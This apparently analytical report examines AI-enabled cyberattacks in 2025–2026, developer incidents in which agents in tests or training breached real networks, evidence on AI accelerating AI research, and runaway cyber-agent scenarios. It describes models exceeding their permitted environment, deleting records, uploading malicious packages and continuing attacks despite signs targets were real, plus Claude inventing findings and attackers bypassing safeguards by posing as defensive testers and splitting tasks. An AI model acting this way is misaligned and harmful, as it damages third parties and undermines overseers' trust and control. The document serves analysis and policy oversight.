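Since 2025, AI agents have also broken into real computers whose owners had not agreed to any test. Sometimes a person directed the agent at its target. In other cases, an AI company was training or testing a model, and the agent got onto the internet and into someone else's network. These break-ins measure skill less well than controlled tests do, but they are better evidence of who is harmed, how soon the victim's government finds out, and what that government can do in response.

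### A spying campaign that needed few people

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed someone using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

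The operators picked the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

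Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and pattern of the requests and did not publish the calculation, so the figure is rough. In one example it gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If an operator spent ten minutes on every four hours of an agent's work, one person could oversee 24 intrusions at once. The real number was probably lower, because someone had to check everything Claude reported. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries.

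The security blog mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces for other investigators to follow. It also asked why Chinese spies would use an American service when they had plenty of Chinese models. The first complaint is fair, since outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for both the attribution and AI's share of the work. The second is weaker, because the group may have wanted the best model available.

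Using an American service exposed the group in a way that an open-weight model would not have, because Anthropic could read its requests. Over ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, informed victims where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It did not name the countries attacked or say when their governments learned of the intrusions.

### Mexico, and firewalls in 55 countries

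Starting in December 2025, an unknown person used Claude for about a month to break into Mexican government networks. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the hacker wrote to the model in Spanish and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, more than Mexico's population of about 130 million. According to ThePrint, the victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility. Claude at first warned the user about signs of malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government computers.

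Nearly all of this comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that published its findings two to three months after the attack began. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* treats the breach as an allegation and cites Gambit's finding that the hacker used at least 20 security flaws. Gambit has not identified the hacker and doubts that a foreign government was involved.

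The hacker may well have been in Mexico, which would make this a domestic crime committed with a foreign tool. Mexico could repair the flaws on its own, but its investigators would need records from an American company to trace the hacker through the Claude account, and they learned of AI's role from researchers in Israel.

The same article describes a campaign that clearly crossed borders. Researchers at Amazon found that a Russian-speaking attacker had used several commercial AI services to take over more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic into and out of a network, in more than 55 countries. The attacker's language does not establish where they live. The average was about 11 firewalls per country, few enough that a national agency could mistake the attacks for unrelated break-ins. A company with customers worldwide is more likely to see the pattern.

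### The attack on Britain's pensions department

On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion and took many of its services offline. Pylas (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, that by Saturday the department had confirmed the attack was deliberate. The department had no evidence that the attacker had obtained personal details, and it kept paying pensions and benefits as normal. It did not disclose where the attack came from.

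The evidence that the attacker used AI is thin. On the Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that his office kept to the weaker wording that day. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had run the attack itself.

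Speed alone is weak evidence that AI was used, because a fixed program such as WannaCry also moves faster than any person. Commands that adapted to each error faster than a person could type them would be much stronger evidence, as would an AI company's record of the requests. The government may have such evidence without having published it. It also has a motive to stress the attacker's tools, since a breach by advanced AI is less embarrassing than one through neglected software. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that Canada made a similar claim about its own networks on the same day, and that neither government had shown how it knew.

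Britain learned of this attack almost at once because its own staff detected it. It could also disconnect the affected systems without anyone else's permission, although this caused disruption of its own, and the department's online services were still down on 1 December. No one has publicly identified the attacker or the model, so the case cannot yet count as evidence that AI-enabled attacks cross borders.

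### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system although nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a flaw that let it control parts of the server without a password. It read non-public files and left a small test file behind.

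The Australian incident is the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website without an order to attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case overall, but the spies and the Mexican hacker had already used Claude against government agencies.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data involved as aggregated statistics and the impact as "relatively minor".

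The delay caused more anger than the breach. The agent got in on 19 June, and the prime minister's office heard about it 92 days later. Documents that the government released to parliament show where the time went:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it, by 12 August | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
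| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 9 |

OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. It then delayed reporting it because it wanted to give a full account, and has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. OpenAI eventually sent its message to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later.

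Australia could shorten the last nine days without outside help. An official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. The other 83 days depended on OpenAI, because Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own.

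Most of the remedies also depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), offered money for cyber defence, promised to send an executive to parliament and cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report such incidents within a set time, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting it created no new duty. The government also plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

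The review also recommends encouraging leading AI companies to set up research in Australia, to "maximise leverage" over them. This is close to an admission that a government has little influence over a developer that does its work elsewhere.

The breach is also relevant to self-improving agents because it shows that AI development inside a company's own data centres can affect computers in another state's jurisdiction. The Medicare agent was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, and it reached a government server on another continent even though nobody had released or stolen the model. If AI systems run more of this work with less supervision, staff will have more activity to monitor and more chances to miss something. A developer can greatly reduce the danger by closing the connection, and its home government could require it to do so, but Australia can only ask or threaten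 penalties after the fact.

The same OpenAI review found unauthorised access to the websites of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Smalley and Greig also report that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. One developer's training runs therefore affected public bodies in at least two countries within a few months.

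### Test runs that reached strangers' networks

OpenAI had begun its search because of a more serious incident in July 2026, when several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York-based platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

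The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents. It found a fourth in August. In each one, Anthropic had given a Claude model a capture-the-flag task and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.
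- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It copied login details and several hundred rows of a database, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get into the company's database.
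- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them on 24 July and notified the organisations three days later, so at least one victim was not told for at least about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

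In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When they replayed the run in which the research model had stopped, it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

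Anthropic then built an artificial version of the problem, a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent may not apply to real networks.

These were limited failures of control. Each model worked alone on the task it was given, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had tried to hide its actions, copied itself or pursued another aim. Anthropic is judging its own product, which is a reason to wait for the findings of METR, whose investigators have access to Anthropic's staff and the records of the runs. But Anthropic's second assessment was harsher than its first, which makes its account more credible.

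Such behaviour was rare relative to the amount of testing. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends mainly on how often someone leaves a connection open, so better engineering could reduce it to almost nothing. If the rate instead stayed the same while the number of runs grew, there would be more victims. The first search missed the set of runs that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as severe, but Anthropic did not say that it found no milder ones.

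Other developers have had similar accidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report intrusions that Meta and Google have confirmed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another accident at AISI, the British government's AI testing body, which reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

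These incidents probably happened because agents became able to break into ordinary systems before testers learned to contain them, since four large American developers and a government institute are unlikely to have all been unusually careless. None of the disclosures came from a Chinese developer, but that may only mean that Chinese companies disclose less. Several of the American disclosures came after Hugging Face made its breach public, so it is doubtful that outsiders would otherwise have heard of the other incidents.

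### Which borders the incidents crossed

| Case | Operator | Model developer | Victims | Delay before the victims or their governments knew | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | China, according to Anthropic | United States | About 30 targets in several unnamed countries | Undisclosed; Anthropic contacted authorities during its ten-day investigation | Anthropic closed the accounts |
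| Mexican breaches, from December 2025 | Unknown | United States | Mexico | Two to three months until Gambit published its findings | Repair the flaws; seek account records abroad |
| Department for Work and Pensions, November 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Britain | A day at most | Disconnect the systems and investigate |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | United States | United States | Australia | 83 days until OpenAI's email | Repair the flaw; investigate OpenAI |
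| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | United States | United States | Unnamed organisations | About three months or more in the earliest cases | Anthropic stopped the tests and helped with repairs |

The Medicare breach is the best-documented cross-border case, because the company and the government agree on what happened and the government has published its correspondence. Anthropic's account of the spying campaign is the only one available. In that account, the operator, developer and victims were also in different countries. Anthropic has not named the organisations that its test runs affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether those incidents crossed a border.

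Governments learned of intrusions much sooner when their own staff noticed them. Britain knew within a day, while Australia depended on a foreign company to find and report the breach. Better monitoring at home might have shortened Australia's delay, but only OpenAI's records could show why the agent had entered the system or how many others it had tried.

### Damage so far

None of these incidents comes near Shevlane and colleagues' threshold of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They did far less damage than NotPetya, which may have cost $10 billion in 2017 without any AI. The Mexican theft is probably the worst of them, if Gambit's account is right, because nobody can make 150 gigabytes of stolen records secret again. The harm from the spying campaign is harder to judge, since a victim may not know for years what a rival government has done with its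 data.

This record covers little more than a year. The agents in the test accidents had no destructive purpose and mostly looked for a hidden piece of text, although one deleted records. A criminal with the same access could have encrypted everything. But people who did intend harm had capable agents throughout this period, and their known uses of them were theft and spying on a familiar scale.

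Ordinary cyberattacks can do physical damage in several countries at once. Pylas reports that British meat suppliers found their fridges heating up overnight in November, after hackers targeted software that supermarkets across Europe use. Pylas does not attribute the attack to AI. To repeat it, an agent would need only existing techniques and access to a software supplier with customers in many countries.

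### Counting AI-assisted attacks

Individual cases are a poor guide to how common AI-assisted attacks have become, because an attack is reported publicly only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved and decides to disclose it. Anthropic can see misuse of Claude but not of other models. Claude may therefore be prominent in the known attacks more because Anthropic is willing to publish cases than because attackers prefer Claude.

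National agencies see a wider range of attacks. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks that had begun in September, but it did not quantify the rise. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

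Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, the whole month would have brought about 1,600 reports, more than eight times the spring level. The increase is too large to be chance, but it may overstate the rise in attacks, because a single breach at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this is an inference, not something the regulator counted.

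On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). This does not mean that the attackers broke into any systems or caused a blackout. In November the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, had predicted that Britain would probably face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028. If the FBI is right, such attempts were already under way somewhere in the world when he said this.

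Britain, Japan and the United States each reported either more AI-assisted attacks or a surge in attacks that many attribute to AI, all within the same few months. Each may be using "AI-assisted" for anything from a well-written fraudulent email to an agent that runs the whole intrusion, so nobody can add the figures together. But the shared timing is fairly good evidence that something changed in autumn 2026.

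In the NCSC's view, the attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and good security practice would prevent nearly all those it has seen. This counts against the claim that one state acting alone can do little about cyberattacks. The accidents largely support the NCSC's view, since Anthropic's models got into the first three organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. However, the attacks an agency sees are likely to include the clumsier ones, and better attackers may go unnoticed. Every hospital and small supplier also has to follow good practice, since criminals can pick the weakest. Good practice offers less protection against previously unknown flaws, such as the one OpenAI's models used to leave their test environment.

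## Company records of AI systems building AI systems

Controlled tests can show how well an AI agent runs a small research project, but not whether AI is speeding up research at a company with a large staff and huge data centres. The evidence for that is in the companies' own records, which report the share of their code that AI writes, the share of their research that AI leads, and how fast their models are becoming more capable. Only the last of these measures progress directly, and it doesn't show what caused the progress.

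### Why 90 per cent of the code is not ten times the progress

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put the share at 80 per cent in June, while a headline in The Decoder had already put it above 90 per cent before the September count. The figures may differ because of how code was counted, for instance code that a person had corrected.

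Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: three to write the code, two to decide what to test and interpret the results, and five for the experiments to run. If AI writes 90 per cent of the code almost instantly, staff need 0.3 weeks to write the rest. The project then takes 7.3 weeks and is about 1.4 times as fast. If staff also spend a week checking the AI's code, the project takes 8.3 weeks and is about 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and without errors, the project would still take seven weeks.

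AI's share of the code can also rise without saving staff time. If staff write the same 100 lines as before and AI adds 900 lines of extra checks and charts, AI has written 90 per cent of the code. But code that takes little effort to produce could help more than this example suggests if it lets staff run several projects at once and they have enough computing power for all the experiments.

Anthropic also said in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In the discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader explained why such a rise is hard to interpret. Suppose staff used to spend half their time coding, and all useful code needs a matching amount of other work. If coding then takes no time, they can at most double the other work, so they can use at most twice as much code. A 45-fold rise therefore suggests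 that much of the new code adds little to research, or that AI has sped up the other work too. Another reader said that AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This figure comes closer to measuring automated AI research than the share of code written by Claude, because leading a task involves more than writing the code for it.

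The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Epoch AI's tests found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The rise since February is probably too large for rating bias to explain, unless the raters or the method changed. But the estimate measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from its share of the progress. If the tasks Claude leads are routine ones that used to take up 10 per cent of staff time, handing them over gives staff only 11 per cent more time for everything else.

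Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses what to do next at difficult moments in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's account of an internal experiment. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This suggests that AI's contribution is spreading from programming to the direction of research, although people had already chosen the sessions' research questions.

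### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside check of these claims. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

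In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks with clear answers. Lorica points out that the gain on messier work could differ.

The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. If the best score had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, the pace would be 1.9 times the old one. METR's estimates depend considerably on which models and methods it uses:

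| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice; 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Only the first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate.

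Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including more internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders would have trouble reproducing the higher figure, which depends on those internal models. Using public models alone, someone could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

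METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose growth in computing power and improvements in software each supply half of all progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

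Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra settles on about ten times, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but the closeness of the two figures is less impressive than it looks. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) called a survey of staff weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and because people have trouble judging such effects accurately.

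Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 because of a training method that OpenAI had used a year earlier, rather than because of help from AI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup, which was similar in size to Anthropic's. OpenAI's faster pace then stayed roughly constant, so a year of sustained speed at Anthropic does not by itself point to AI assistance.

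Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helps but argues that its share is less than half. METR's finding about computing power concerned training, whereas Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power used for experiments. In Tadepalli's formula,

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If a company doubles both labour and computing power, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent would leave about 44 per cent for AI's labour. AI could still be the underlying cause, since a company might buy the extra computing power only because AI lets its staff use it. But the distinction matters for governments because, if experiments need a lot of computing power, a government could slow the process by limiting it.

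The best evidence for deciding between these explanations is not public. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of this material has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

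### A threshold at twice the old pace

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that the speedup could plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The gap between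 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty, so the public wording was more definite than the data allowed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones.

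### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

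AI made 91.3 per cent of DeepMind's code changes as of September, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 per cent of the requests to add code to the company's shared programs were fully autonomous, meaning a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the rest, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

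Anthropic and DeepMind reported similar shares of AI-written code but very different changes in pace. The difference may be real, since Anthropic may give AI systems larger pieces of work. METR's lower figure for all developers would also be consistent with a smaller speed-up outside Anthropic. But the companies measured pace with different indexes, and METR did not examine DeepMind's records as it had Anthropic's.

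On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, which is assistance to human researchers rather than recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

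Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October finding can both be true. If new improvements are getting harder to find, AI may be a major reason that progress has kept its pace instead of slowing. Or the pace may have changed after September. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and a company that has just released several models has a commercial reason to present them as the start of something larger.

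### The AI Security Institute's letter

On Saturday 28 November, the same weekend as Kavukcuoglu's interview, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. His office said he had pressed them on what they were seeing in their research. On Sunday, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham an assessment of the growing risks, which he asked them to publish the next day.

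De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that if development stayed on its present course, AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it, and that this could do considerable harm. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows today's safety methods will be enough for much more capable systems. Self's *Burnham* (2026) quotes the letter's main passages.

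These claims differ in strength. The claim about faster development describes the present and fits METR's findings, though not DeepMind's. The claim about control is a forecast, and the directors say how unsure they are. The lack of evidence that safety techniques will be adequate is a reason to test them, but it does not show that they will fail.

The directors ended by warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of companies nearing recursive self-improvement, "may only become available once it is already under way". Anthropic's record supports this. METR thinks the company may have crossed its early-warning threshold with the models it had in July, but the public learned this only on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months did before. Some delay is unavoidable even with full access, because results from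 several models are needed to distinguish a lasting change of pace from one unusually good model.

However, the warning is not evidence of acceleration, because it would apply equally well if nothing unusual were happening. For comparison, OpenAI's progress did speed up in 2024, but the speedup did not keep compounding.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, is much firmer evidence, but it concerns cyberattack. OpenAI's model took over the test's Zero Energy network in all 12 runs. The network's design had been through a security review, AISI reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Experts had spent five months designing the challenge, according to The News International's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra raises cyberattack fears after breaking UK security test* (2026). The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin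 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so the test shows that OpenAI's models improved a lot. But AISI would need OpenAI's records of how it built the models to find out how much of that improvement came from AI systems working on their successors.

### Evidence that other governments cannot check

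A foreign government can test how well a model can carry out cyberattacks if the developer gives it access, as OpenAI did. Developers can refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI in September. A government can also test open-weight models without permission and study attacks on its own networks, but it has no comparable way to measure how fast a foreign laboratory is automating its research.

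On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The company accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

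Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the committee has to judge the risks to Britain and should see the material even if there was a reason not to publish it. He also saw the refusal as a sign that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic's concern has some basis, because a leaked account of how to speed up AI research could make the AI race faster. Sharing a confidential copy would carry much less of that risk than publication, though each additional reader would add some.

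The United States is in a stronger position than Britain to obtain this evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else it knows. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The United States could therefore probably obtain most of the decisive evidence if it chose to, while other states would have to rely on the United States or the companies to share it. This is a narrower claim than that no state can control self-improving AI.

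METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine sensitive records without publishing them. But METR was there because Anthropic agreed, and the British parliament has so far been unable to get even METR's full report.

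## Scenarios, growth models and expert surveys

No known test or incident has come close to causing extreme harm, so the case that offensive cyber capabilities or self-improving agents could cause it depends on events that have not happened. To reason about such events, researchers write scenarios, extend trends, build growth models and ask experts for probabilities.

A scenario is a chain of events in which every step must happen for the outcome to occur. If there are six steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has a 1.6 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per step, it has a 53 per cent chance. A scenario can therefore be plausible at every step and still be unlikely. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that there may be several routes to the same harm, so blocking one does not remove the risk.

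In the three scenarios below, a link is called observed if it has happened outside experiments, tested if it has happened only in experiments, and assumed if it has not happened.

### Cyber agents that sustain themselves

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. Such an agent would at least match a criminal group of ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million to spend. Ee and colleagues expect states to build the first ones and criminals to follow as costs fall. In their scenario, the operators lose control of an agent, which then spreads to servers in many countries and funds itself through theft or fraud.

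| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes over a company-sized network alone | Tested | GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs, with nobody defending the network |
| It does the same against alert defenders, for weeks | Assumed | No published result |
| Someone sends it out with little supervision | Observed in part | The spies who used Claude in 2025 still approved the main steps |
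| Its operators lose control | Observed briefly | Agents from several developers entered strangers' systems during training or tests, but none is known to have outlasted its run |
| It copies itself to other countries | Tested | An open-weight model did so on servers that researchers had prepared |
| It buys or steals enough computing to continue | Assumed | In a 2025 test, agents could not get past cloud companies' identity checks |
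| Authorities fail to remove it | Observed for ordinary malware | Some large networks of hijacked computers have lasted for years |

Obtaining enough computing power looks like one of the hardest steps. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first agents of this kind would need tens to hundreds of H100 chips. In the hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues, eight hours on one H100 cost less than $36. At that rate, a hundred chips would cost up to about $324,000 a month. A skilled thief could raise that much. North Korean hackers stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but they are people with state backing who can open accounts and launder money. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps shrinking by a factor of two to three each year, the monthly cost would fall to between $12,000 and $40,000 in three years.

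An agent can copy itself only if it can access its own parameters, so it must be an open-weight or stolen model. The best open-weight models are still less capable of cyberattacks than the best closed ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a joint British and American test from July 2026, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on a 32-step simulated network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

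Ee and colleagues think early runaway agents might run out of money or computing power before doing much damage. An agent's aims could also drift, or its developer might still be able to shut it down. Later agents might survive as "roaches of the internet", living on poorly protected computers while the authorities kept their numbers down. That balance could break if new training methods let an escaped agent improve itself with few resources, which would combine self-improvement with offensive cyber capabilities. It could also break if a corrupt official or a militia sheltered the agent's servers in return for money. Ee and colleagues call this last possibility highly speculative, because the agent would have to negotiate very skilfully and overcome people's distrust of it.

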